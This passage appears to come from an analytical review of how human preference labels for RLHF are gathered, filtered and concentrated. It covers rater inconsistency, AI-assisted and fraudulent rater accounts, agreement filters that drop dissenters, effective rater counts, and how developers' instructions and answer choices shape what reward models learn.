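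Survey researchers have known for decades that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Converse, in which people's answers to some political questions had little relation to their answers months earlier. They argue that the same thing happens in RLHF, and that developers should find out whether a label expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

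Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which a participant gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference to report. They attributed 14 to preferences that people made up on the spot, 4 to confusion or inattention, and 1 to a real but unsettled view.

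They picked these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions don't show what share of all labels is meaningless. Some of the differences may also be reasonable, because PRISM participants scored up to four opening replies side by side. A plain greeting may deserve a high score next to three bad replies and a low one next to three better ones.

The evidence on wording is stronger. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The prompts included three pairs that the researchers considered the same request in different words. About 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, three pairs is a small set, and the rate ranged from 5% to 24% across the pairs.

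Few datasets show raters the same item twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues also devised an inconsistency ratio that doesn't need repeats. They group the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For rater $a$ and theme $t$,

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within } t}{\text{average variance of equally many of } a\text{'s scores picked at random}}.$$

A ratio well below 1 means a rater scores prompts on the same theme more similarly than unrelated prompts. The researchers take this as a sign of a stable preference, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of a weak or missing one.

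That reading is questionable, because prompts on one theme can vary widely in how harmful they are. Suppose a rater scores five privacy prompts 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100, which gives a variance of 1,360. If the rater's scores on random sets of five prompts have the same average variance, the ratio is 1, yet the rater may have carefully ranked the privacy prompts from trivial to dangerous. Another rater scores them 70, 70, 75, 80 and 80, for a variance of 20. If the average variance for this rater's random sets is 400, the ratio is 0.05, although the rater may have seen the word "password" and barely read on.

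Most raters had an average ratio below 1. The half with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Removing the high-ratio raters would therefore raise the dataset's average harm score. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix simulation that drew five raters per prompt, the verdict changed on 17 prompts with only low-ratio raters and on 11 with only high-ratio raters.

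The ratio doesn't show whether the permissive raters answered carelessly or sincerely thought the prompts less harmful. If they were careless, the stricter verdicts are the better ones, but if they were sincere, the filter has removed a point of view. The researchers leave open whether filtering by the ratio would produce a better reward model.

A person's judgment may also shift with fatigue or distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, define a rater's state as their mood, attention and self-control while they work, and a rater state shift as a systematic, sustained change in that state caused by working conditions. They worry that labels may then reflect how the raters felt as well as how good the answers were.

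Individual good and bad days mostly cancel out across a large pool of raters, but a shift that everyone shares does not. Suppose raters would normally split evenly between a blunt reply and a soothing one, and weeks of reading disturbing material make each of them 10 percentage points more likely to choose the soothing one. The soothing reply then gets 60% of the votes, and hiring more raters under the same conditions only makes that 60% estimate more precise. An agreement check wouldn't flag the shift, because the chance that two raters agree rises slightly, from 50% to 52%.

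Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any such effect. They propose five predictions and a pilot study, which would look for unusually quick and intense emotional validation in the answers of public models. Finding it would be indirect evidence at best, since a model could pick up the style in other ways. A more direct test would randomly assign raters to disturbing or neutral work and then give both groups the same comparisons. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that much less is known about people who compare answers.

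### Pasted answers and false identities

Some labels come from a chatbot instead of the rater. The best measurement of this so far is by Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users with their work records on Prolific, the survey panel that PRISM used. Of these users, 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but only 1% of the 712,930 submissions were AI-assisted. Twenty-one people, 5% of the group, made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

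About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, so the problem extends beyond written text. In more than half, AI helped with a subjective question, such as one about the person's own attitudes. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, almost the same rate as for the others. The true share of AI-assisted work could be higher than 1%, because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT use and most of these people also used other AI services. It could also be lower, because weekly ChatGPT users are probably more likely than other workers to ask for its help.

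The share of raters who submit AI-written answers seems to depend heavily on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each. They suspected AI-written answers from 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the MTurk participants. Both figures are estimates, because they had no confirmed cases to test their method against. On MTurk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together or been the same person.

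Fully automated respondents are a separate problem, and estimates of how common they are conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found that 11% to 16% of those on MTurk were automated, compared with 1% or fewer on every other platform. It also found that differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms mattered several times more than bots or AI help. Its lead author works for Prolific, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports, so the company has an interest in the result. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), 6% to 41% of participants failed tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

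All of these figures come from research studies. There seem to be no comparable public measurements for the managed workforces and expert networks that supply feedback to AI developers.

It also seems that no one knows how many raters work under someone else's name, though there is clearly a market for accounts. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real or fake AI-training accounts. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* posed as buyers and account holders. People in Kenya told the reporters they worked through Canadian or Italian accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, which pays more in richer countries. One said the Canadian account's owner let him keep half the pay. The reporters also paid $100 for an account that never arrived, so the sellers' claims deserve some caution. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch it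 requires every contributor to pass identity verification, and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.

Someone using a borrowed account may judge answers well, but the records of who is in the rater pool will be wrong. A developer that wants to know what Italians prefer, and pays for Italian raters, may be getting a Kenyan's guess. If one person runs ten accounts, that person's opinion looks like agreement among ten people.

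Raters who paste in a chatbot's judgment can also create false agreement. Suppose ten raters compare two answers on a question that divides people evenly. Four of them ask the same chatbot, which picks answer A, and the other six split three to three. Answer A wins 7 to 3, and the three raters who sincerely chose B look unreliable.

Platforms look for false accounts and AI use by checking identities, watching for signs of automation and comparing a person's work over time. Tracking people across many tasks should help, because a few people account for most cases. Without the top 5% of workers, the rate that Sehgal and colleagues found would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. Judging whether AI wrote a single piece of text is much harder. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers and concluded that nobody can yet do it reliably.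 Among the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and some of those 44 had rejected work or blocked people because of it. Because the signs of AI use are unreliable, these researchers may have punished some honest workers.

Raters are sometimes allowed to use AI. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a set of open reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let raters consult search engines and AI assistants but forbade them to leave the whole decision to an AI.

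### What a quality filter removes

Developers need to remove careless and fake labels, and agreement with other raters is a cheap way to look for them. The case against relying on it goes like this:

1. A developer usually can't observe care directly, so it uses agreement with the majority as a stand-in.
2. Careless raters agree with the majority less often than careful raters who share its views.
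3. Careful raters who hold a minority view also agree with it less often.
4. A filter that sees only agreement can't tell these two groups apart, so a cutoff strict enough to remove most careless raters may remove the dissenters as well.

If that happens, the quality filter reduces the range of people who influence the model, even though nobody chose to exclude anyone's opinion.

How serious this is depends on how often careful raters disagree. Suppose a pool of 100 raters has 70 careful raters who share the majority view, 20 careful raters who disagree with them on 40% of comparisons, and 10 who click at random. The dissenters match the majority 60% of the time and the random clickers match it 50% of the time, so a developer that requires 75% agreement with the majority removes both groups.

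| | Careful raters only | Everyone, before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontested comparisons | 100% to 0% | 95% to 5% | 100% to 0% |
| Contested comparisons | 78% to 22% | 75% to 25% | 100% to 0% |

The filter corrects the results on uncontested comparisons. On contested ones, the random clickers had distorted the result by about 3 percentage points, and the filter distorts it by 22. If the developer had very many labels from each person, a cutoff between 50% and 60% agreement with the majority would separate the two groups. With only 20 comparisons per person, about a quarter of the clickers would match the majority at least 12 times, which is the dissenters' average. If more than half of the comparisons were contested, the dissenters would match the majority less often than the random clickers. Some aggregation rules can preserve minority views, but only if a filter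 hasn't already deleted the labels that express them.

The usual reply is that developers can safely filter labels on objective tasks. If a sum has one correct answer, a rater who marks another as correct has made a mistake, and removing that label discards no one's opinion. Developers can also use such tasks as gold questions, drop the raters who fail them, and keep all the remaining raters' labels on contested questions. Xu and Malkin's survey gives this some support. Only 67% of the people they suspected of using AI answered a simple reading question correctly, compared with 91% of the others.

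Filtering can also produce good reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues filtered 40 million comparisons down to 26 million, partly by checking whether the predictions of reward models trained on earlier labels matched the recorded preference. Their best model beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks. But a benchmark with one answer marked correct per question can't show whether filtering removed a minority's preferences.

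The reply works only if someone can separate objective tasks from contested ones, and many comparisons are both, like the earlier one between two accurate answers about a new drug. In the Skywork project, language models tagged each comparison for how objective and how controversial it was, and people corrected the tags only in the part of the data they verified by hand. A wrong tag could make a difference of values look like an error. A rater who passes the objective tasks may also be careless elsewhere, for example by checking every sum and then clicking quickly through the questions about politics.

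Even on an objective task, the developer has to filter by correctness rather than agreement. The Skywork rules require raters to use a search engine to check facts and to have an AI assistant run any code. Anthropic's raters often rewarded answers with dead links. A rater who opened the links and marked those answers down would have disagreed with the others, so an agreement filter could have removed the most careful rater.

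## When a few raters supply most of the labels

A project that filters no one out still gives some raters more weight than others, because the usual way of fitting a model counts labels rather than raters, and some people supply far more labels. A rater who supplies many labels doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the model, so it helps to distinguish three measures.

### Label share, effective number and leave-out influence

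Label share is the fraction of all labels that came from one rater or group. The effective number of raters condenses everyone's shares into a single figure. If $s_i$ is the share of rater $i$,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two labels drawn at random came from the same person. When 100 people supply 1% each, that chance is 1% and the effective number is 100. If one of them supplies half the labels and the other 99 split the rest evenly, the effective number falls to about 4, meaning the labels are about as concentrated as if four people had each supplied a quarter.

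Neither measure takes account of what anyone chose. Leave-out influence does, because it is the change in the trained scores when the project removes one rater's or group's labels and fits the model again. Suppose a pool compares answers A and B 1,000 times:

| | Labels for A | Labels for B | Label share | Score gap without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific rater | 300 | 100 | 40% | 1.10 |
| Dissenter | 0 | 60 | 6% | 1.37 |
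| Everyone else | 450 | 90 | 54% | 0.63 |

With all the labels, A leads by 750 to 250 and the Bradley–Terry gap is ln 3, or 1.10. The prolific rater picks A three times in four, exactly as often as the rest of the pool, so removing those 400 labels makes the estimate of the gap less precise but doesn't change it. Removing the dissenter's labels changes the gap by 0.27, even though the dissenter supplied less than a sixth as many labels as the prolific rater.

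A project has to test the influence of groups of raters as well as individuals. If ten raters share an unusual taste, removing any one of them changes little because the other nine remain. A rater's influence also depends on the subject. In Bai and colleagues' 2022 project at Anthropic, raters wrote their own messages to the model, so someone with 4% of all the labels could have supplied every label on tenancy disputes. The effective number of raters on that subject would then be one, however high it was for the whole project.

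Refitting a large reward model once for every rater would take a lot of compute. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, avoid this by estimating how a reward model's error on a chosen test set would change if training gave one label slightly more weight. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. Their method was better at finding the flipped labels than GPT-4o or standard outlier detectors. When they ran it on the original data, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong.

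Adding up the estimates for all of one person's labels would approximate that person's leave-out influence, but the method assumes small changes, so it may work badly for someone who supplied 40% of the data. The result also depends on who labelled the test set. If the most prolific raters labelled it, anyone with different tastes would seem to make the model worse.

### Anthropic's twenty most prolific raters

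Bai and colleagues looked up which of their Mechanical Turk recruits had produced the most data, instead of assessing everyone. They found that roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of it. The paper doesn't date this count, but it probably refers to an early phase, because the paper describes it before the steps that built the regular team.

The researchers then judged these 20 people mainly on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were. They guessed that people who wrote well and drew the model into interesting discussions would also be better judges of its answers, and spot-checking someone's writing was simpler than checking their labels. They banned a few workers for very poor work. The workers they liked went onto a "select" list, joined a Slack channel and stayed for the rest of the research. The researchers did not consider careful raters who had done only a handful of comparisons.

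The same paper gives some reason to doubt the guess that good writers are also better judges. The team later scored raters on how well they reviewed other people's conversations, and these scores matched poorly with its own spot-checks of the conversations the raters had written. The review scores were noisy, so this is weak evidence that good writers judge no better than others, but it leaves the selection method with little support.

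If 20 people supplied 80% of the labels in equal shares, each supplied 4%, and the squares of their shares add up to 20 × 0.0016 = 0.032. Unequal shares among the 20 would raise that sum, as would every label from anyone else, so the effective number of raters can't have been more than 1/0.032, or about 31. The 20 and the 80% are both rounded. The ceiling would be 44 if 25 people supplied 75% of the labels, and 21 if 15 people supplied 85%. For comparison, 143 workers answered Anthropic's demographic survey.

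Selection didn't spread the work much more widely. Because the Mechanical Turk half of the 30-person regular team supplied 80% to 85% of its comparisons, the team's effective number would have been only 20 to 22 even if everyone within each half had been equally active. (The paper also says that Mechanical Turk supplied about 80% of its datasets, which is a separate figure from the 80% that came from the 20 most prolific people.)

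None of this shows how much those 20 people influenced the model. If they chose as other raters would have, their large share of the labels made little difference. Anthropic could check by removing their labels and refitting the model, but outsiders can't, because the public version of the data doesn't show which rater gave which label.

### Ten raters against ninety

A small group can also reverse the result. Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, which differ only in style. Ten prefer A and give 900 labels each. The other 90 prefer B and give 50 each. A wins by 9,000 labels to 4,500, although most raters prefer B.

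| | People | Labels | Share per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A | 10 | 9,000 | 6.7% |
| Prefer B | 90 | 4,500 | 0.37% |

The pooled labels favour A by 67% to 33%, a score gap of ln 2, or +0.69. Weighting each rater equally favours B by 90% to 10%, a gap of −2.20. The squares of the raters' shares of the labels add up to about 0.0457, and the reciprocal gives an effective number of raters of about 22 out of 100.

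That 22 is a reason to check whether a few raters decided the result, but it can't show that they did, since it would be the same if all 100 people had preferred A. Removing raters one at a time doesn't reveal much here either. Without one of A's supporters, the gap falls only from 0.69 to 0.59. But without six of them, A has 3,600 labels against B's 4,500, so removing six of the 100 people is enough to reverse the result. Removing any number of B's supporters would only extend A's lead.

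Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a simplified case in which raters always answer a given question the same way and each rater supplies the same share of the labels on every kind of question. Training on the pooled labels then has the same average effect as picking one rater at random, with probability equal to that rater's share of the labels, and letting that person decide everything. Economists call this a random dictatorship. In the example above, there is a two-in-three chance of picking one of the ten people who prefer A.

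Under the lottery, nobody can gain by lying about which answer they prefer. But the proof assumes that each rater's chance of being drawn is fixed. On a platform that pays by the task, raters can raise their chance by doing more tasks, unless the project caps or reweights their labels.

### How labels pile up

Ordinary differences between raters multiply, so a few raters can supply a large share of the labels. Suppose a project has 80 raters. Half work three times as many hours a week as the other half, half are three times as fast, and half stay on the project three times as long. If these traits are unrelated, ten raters have all three and ten have none. Each rater with all three supplies 27 times as many labels as each rater with none, and the ten with all three supply 42% of the total. The effective number of raters is 41. If the fast raters also tend to work longer hours, that number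 is lower.

In Anthropic's project, the way the researchers assigned tasks widened the differences in output that came from raters' speed and appetite for work. They regularly sent tasks to a select group of workers, while the larger group got mainly red-teaming tasks, less regularly. This is sensible when researchers need data quickly, but it gives more work to raters who have already been prolific, which increases their share of the labels.

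A few people often supply most of the labels in other language research too. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) examined eight datasets on which annotators disagree and found that in four of them, a small group had produced most of the examples. In three others, only a handful of people took part, and nearly all of them labelled everything. This also happens in unpaid projects such as OpenAssistant, where some volunteers contributed far more than others.

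Researchers now treat it as normal for a few raters to supply most of the labels. *ResponseRank* (2025) built smaller samples of the MultiPref preference data by adding one annotator's whole set of comparisons at a time. Picking comparisons at random could have left some annotators with only one, which the researchers considered unrealistic.

### Raters who resemble one another

The effective number does not account for correlation between raters, so it would be 1,000 for a pool of 1,000 equally active raters even if they all came from the same town and had taken the same training course. Survey statisticians have long had to deal with this problem. They learn less about a country from interviewing 20 people in one village than from interviewing 20 people in 20 villages, because neighbours tend to give similar answers.

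They correct for it with the design effect, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to raters who share a vendor. For groups of $n$ raters who give one label each,

$$D = 1 + (n - 1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the members of a group are. It is 0 if they resemble each other no more than they resemble outsiders, and 1 if they always give the same answer. Dividing the number of raters by $D$ gives the number of independent raters who would yield an equally precise estimate.

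With five vendors, 200 raters at each and $\rho = 0.1$, $D$ is 20.9, so 1,000 raters are worth about 48 independent ones. Doubling the workforce at all five vendors would raise this only to 49. The figure can't pass 50, the number of vendors divided by $\rho$, however many people those vendors hire. Spreading the original 1,000 raters over ten vendors would raise it to 92, provided the vendors really differ in whom they hire and how they train them.

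The value of 0.1 is illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured $\rho$ for people who compare AI answers, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, and it probably varies by subject. Raters at one firm may be no more alike than strangers when they judge a recipe, but much more alike when they judge an answer about their country's politics.

Raters from one vendor will probably label somewhat alike, because they pass the same tests, read the same guidance and may live in the same region. At Anthropic, the researchers talked with the select workers on Slack every day and discussed difficult cases with the whole group as they came up. If 15 people then label a new case the way they agreed to in that discussion, their labels are closer to one opinion than to 15.

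Sharing a demographic background may matter less than this suggests, at least for how people use a rating scale. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a separate correction for each of 1,394 PRISM participants, because one person's 60 out of 100 may be another's 80. These personal corrections predicted new scores with 8.58% less error than a single correction for everyone. Raj then checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained the differences between people. Only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in how generously people scored.

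So two raters of the same age and region may use the scale quite differently, and a demographically varied pool may not vary in how its raters use the scale. But this finding from the PRISM data concerns only the level and spread of people's scores, and background may still affect which answer they prefer. The data also can't reveal a vendor effect, because every PRISM participant came through Prolific.

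### Is a concentrated pool worse?

The statistical case against concentration depends on how much people differ. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive a limit on how far a reward model's error on its training data can stray from its error on the wider population. If $m$ raters give $n$ labels each, then for a large pool the limit is roughly proportional to

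$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)},$$

where $W$ is the variation within each person's results and $B$ is the variation between people. More labels from the same raters shrink only $W/n$. The part that comes from $B$ remains even with infinitely many labels, and only more raters can reduce it. For a fixed number of labels, the limit is lowest when every label comes from a separately drawn rater.

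A simple estimate shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 labels to find out how often people prefer A, and the true figure is 60%. On one question, each rater is unsure and picks A 60% of the time. On another, 60% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B.

| Who gives the 10,000 labels | Typical error if everyone is equally unsure | Typical error if people are firmly divided |
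|---|---|---|
| 20 raters, 500 labels each | 0.5 points | 11 points |
| 200 raters, 50 labels each | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 10,000 raters, 1 label each | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

Collecting most of the labels from a few raters does no harm when everyone is alike. But when people are divided, a random group of 20 raters has about a one in eight chance of including more people who prefer B than A, and their 10,000 labels will then make the wrong answer look well established. The risk may be higher in real pools, because the people who supply most of the labels are not chosen at random.

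Barreto and colleagues tested their analysis with simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. A reward model that adapts to individuals predicted the preferences of 500 new simulated people better when it was trained on more raters. But simulated raters never misread a question or improve with practice, so the experiment doesn't test the main argument for relying on a few raters, which is that practice makes them more reliable.

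Concentration also makes a project vulnerable to one rater's habits or mistakes. Suppose one rater supplies 4% of the labels and always picks a blunt answer over a cautious one, while the remaining labels split evenly. The blunt answer then wins 52% to 48%. With the weak penalty used earlier ($\tau = 0.1$) and a starting model that is blunt half the time, the ideal trained model would be blunt more than twice as often as cautious. The rater may sincerely prefer blunt answers, but may instead have misunderstood the task or be pasting in a chatbot's choices. If so, no other rater supplies enough labels to offset the error.

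The rater could also be trying to steer the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that raters can manipulate existing training methods by misreporting their preferences, making the model worse for others. It also proves that any method immune to this manipulation must, in the worst case, produce a model well short of the best possible one, even with unlimited labels. Because preventing manipulation through the training method can make the model much worse, a developer has more reason to limit how many labels any one rater can supply.

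### The case for a small team

Liu, Zeng and colleagues built their Skywork reward models with fewer than 20 trained annotators, some of them the researchers themselves. The annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair. Their work covered only a couple of percent of the final training data, and AI systems extended it to the rest, but the researchers credit the human work with most of the improvement. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the starting data barely helped, but a small model trained on 290,000 curated comparisons beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times its size.

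This is good evidence that a small, careful team can do better than a mass of unchecked labels. It doesn't show that 20 careful people do better than 2,000 equally careful ones, because the project never compared them. It also shows that a group's share of the labels can understate its influence. Fewer than 20 people directly labelled a tiny fraction of the data, but their judgments guided the machine labelling of millions of other pairs.

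A small team is also easier to talk to. Anthropic's select workers reported bugs as they found them, and the researchers could send new guidance to all of them in one message. The researchers had also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers and found the quality considerably lower, though they relied on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. A rater who has compared 3,000 answers has probably also learned to spot invented statistics that would fool a newcomer.

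Experience can also narrow a rater's work. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition and suspected that raters who had done the task many times drifted towards more esoteric conversations. A model trained on those conversations would learn less about the dull requests that make up much of ordinary use.

The project's results don't settle the matter. Raters preferred its final model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but these raters were the project's own crowdworkers. A model that had learned the tastes of 20 people could have done well because many of the same people were judging it. Bai and colleagues themselves advise caution about the figure.

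A small expert team works well for questions with a checkable answer, but 20 raters can't represent a population on questions that divide people, however skilled they are. If a project collects labels for both kinds of question, relying on the same few raters throughout may distort the labels for the divisive ones.

### Testing models on people they haven't learned from

The most direct way to look for harm is to train a model on some people's work and test it on other people's. Geva, Goldberg and Berant did this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) with three datasets in which crowd workers wrote questions or sentences. In one of them, the science quiz OpenBookQA, a single worker wrote 24% of the examples.

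They first trained a language model to guess who had written an example. It recognised the most productive authors well in the two smaller datasets and poorly in the largest, which had 380 authors. They then held back all the examples by five minor contributors, trained on the rest, and compared accuracy on the held-back examples with accuracy on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell in all five tests, by 12 to 23 percentage points. On the other two datasets, it fell in only about half of them.

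Geva and colleagues tested whether the prolific authors' examples were simply harder than average by moving some of their held-back examples into the training data, keeping its total size the same. In the two smaller datasets, accuracy on those authors' remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. The model had therefore just needed training on those people's writing, and their examples were not too hard for it. In the largest dataset the change was marginal, perhaps because the examples were spread more evenly across authors and there were many more of them.

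In a small pool, it matters who the workers are as well as how many there are. *Cascading Biases* (2022) compared models trained on questions by the third of workers who relied most on shortcuts with models trained on the same amount of work by randomly chosen workers. The models trained on the shortcut-takers' questions nearly always did worse on other people's questions. A project that keeps its fastest workers may be unknowingly selecting for these shortcuts.

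These results apply only partly to preference comparisons, because a rater who picks between two ready-made answers writes no text that could show a personal style, as a quiz author does. Anthropic's raters are an intermediate case, since they wrote the messages and also chose the replies.

For preference data, Raj trained a reward model on ratings from 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others. It correctly predicted their preferred answer 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The modest score could reflect differences of taste, inconsistent ratings or a weak model. PRISM also gave everyone a similar number of conversations, so the test can't show what would have happened if 20 people had done most of the rating.

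An experiment could separate these explanations. A developer would train several reward models on the same number of labels for the same pairs of answers, some with labels from 20 heavy contributors and others with labels from hundreds of light ones. It would then test them all on people who had labelled none of the training data, scoring factual and contested questions separately. If the models did equally well on both, concentration would be harmless. If the 20-person models did better on factual questions but worse on contested ones, the developer could give the factual questions to heavy contributors and the contested ones to the larger pool. Repeating the training with different sets of 20 people would show how much the results depend on who they are. No published experiment seems to have done this with preference labels.

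It requires knowing which labels came from the same person. An arbitrary number for each rater is enough, so no names are needed. Barreto and colleagues point out that the developer already has this information when it collects the data, so keeping it in the dataset is not hard.

At least five public datasets include such identifiers, though there doesn't seem to be a full count. Raj used three of them: PRISM, PluriHarms and OASST2, a later OpenAssistant release that identifies who wrote the messages. The other two are MultiPref and Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares Community Alignment with PRISM and Anthropic's data.

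| Dataset | Raters | Rater identifiers | Typical comparisons per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 115 listed | No | Unknown |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Yes | 19 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Yes | 67 |

The figure of 115 for Anthropic's data matches the number of general workers who answered its demographic survey, so it is probably not a count of everyone who labelled the data.

Community Alignment suits the experiment best because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. A researcher could run a smaller version on MultiPref, which has 227 annotators. People with a graduate degree in the relevant field supplied two of the four labels on each pair, so the researcher could check whether the busiest annotators agree with these experts more often than occasional annotators do. Neither dataset can show how Anthropic's 20 most prolific raters affected its model, because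 that would require the rater identifiers in Anthropic's records.

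## The influence of those who write the instructions and choose the options

A researcher who decides what raters will compare influences the model without giving any labels. This agenda influence is power over the questions raters see, the answers they can choose between and the standard they judge by. A committee chair who decides which motions come to a vote has similar power, even if the chair can't vote. Refitting a model without one rater's labels shows how much those labels mattered, but it can't show agenda influence, because the researcher has no labels to remove.

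Suppose 1,000 raters give one label each, so each rater contributes 0.1% of the labels. A user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near an ageing father. The raters compare two answers that both advise taking the job, one warmly and the other briskly. Seven hundred raters think the user should stay, but neither answer recommends that, so they choose based on tone. The warm answer wins 600 to 400.

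To see what a reward model can learn from this, suppose an answer's score is $\alpha x + \beta t$, where $x$ is 1 if the answer advises staying and 0 if it advises leaving, and $t$ is 1 if it is warm and 0 if it is brisk. The gap between the two answers is

$$r_A - r_B = \alpha(x_A - x_B) + \beta(t_A - t_B).$$

Both answers have $x = 0$, so the first term is zero for any $\alpha$. The labels give an estimate of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, for $\beta$, but contain no information about $\alpha$. Adding raters or using a fairer aggregation rule wouldn't provide any.

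Offering more answers helps only if some of them differ in what they advise. If the model advises staying in 4% of its answers and the developer draws four answers independently, there is about a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) that at least one advises staying. In the other 85% of cases, the raters still can't express the view that most of them hold.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, includes an early discussion of this problem in a section headed "Who are we aligning to?"

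Part of their answer was the contractors who compared the model's outputs. These contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, the project usually had only one contractor label each comparison.

The researchers also named themselves, and through them OpenAI, as an influence. They wrote the labelling instructions and answered contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers had influence too, because the training prompts came from them. Customers don't necessarily want what their own users want, since a company might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible. The contractors couldn't see what a customer planned to do with an answer. For most of the project, customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the company's own networks.

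Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", which means admitting uncertainty, and they suspected that this instruction was partly why their model hedged too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed things it might depend on, such as the size and weight of the cannonball. The researchers didn't test their suspicion by training a second model under different instructions, but they called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect the data.

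The researchers tested whether their reward models had merely learned the tastes of particular contractors. They split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The small difference suggests that individual quirks had little effect. But all the contractors worked from the researchers' instructions, so a taste that the instructions created would have shown up in the held-out group as well.

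Ouyang and colleagues thought no single system could be trained to match everyone's preferences. They suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values, though someone would still have to decide which groups get a model.

### Community Alignment and the answers nobody offered

Real comparisons are often like the one about the job abroad. Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues at Meta asked people what kinds of answers they wanted from a chatbot, then checked whether models gave such answers unprompted.

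The survey firm YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had chosen three of the answers by hand, one for each end of a scale of values and one in the middle. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

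Most of the requests used one of two scales that social scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy. People's choices were spread widely across both scales in all five countries, and the results looked much alike from country to country.

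The researchers then gave the requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were both secular-rational and self-expressive, a combination found in only 41% of people's scores. In Hindi, some models' scores shifted towards traditional and survival values.

The 41% figure is rough. If the two scales had equal numbers of requests, each person saw about seven per scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone picking at random among the three hand-chosen answers would typically land about 0.15 from the middle, so part of the spread among people is due to chance. An AI judge also placed the models' answers on the scales, and it matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time on the examples they had labelled.

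What a set of four answers contains matters to a developer collecting comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers independently from the same model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Making the models choose their words more randomly didn't reliably help, because the wording of an answer can change while the values it expresses stay the same.

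Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking a model to write all four answers at once and make them "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose to 53%.

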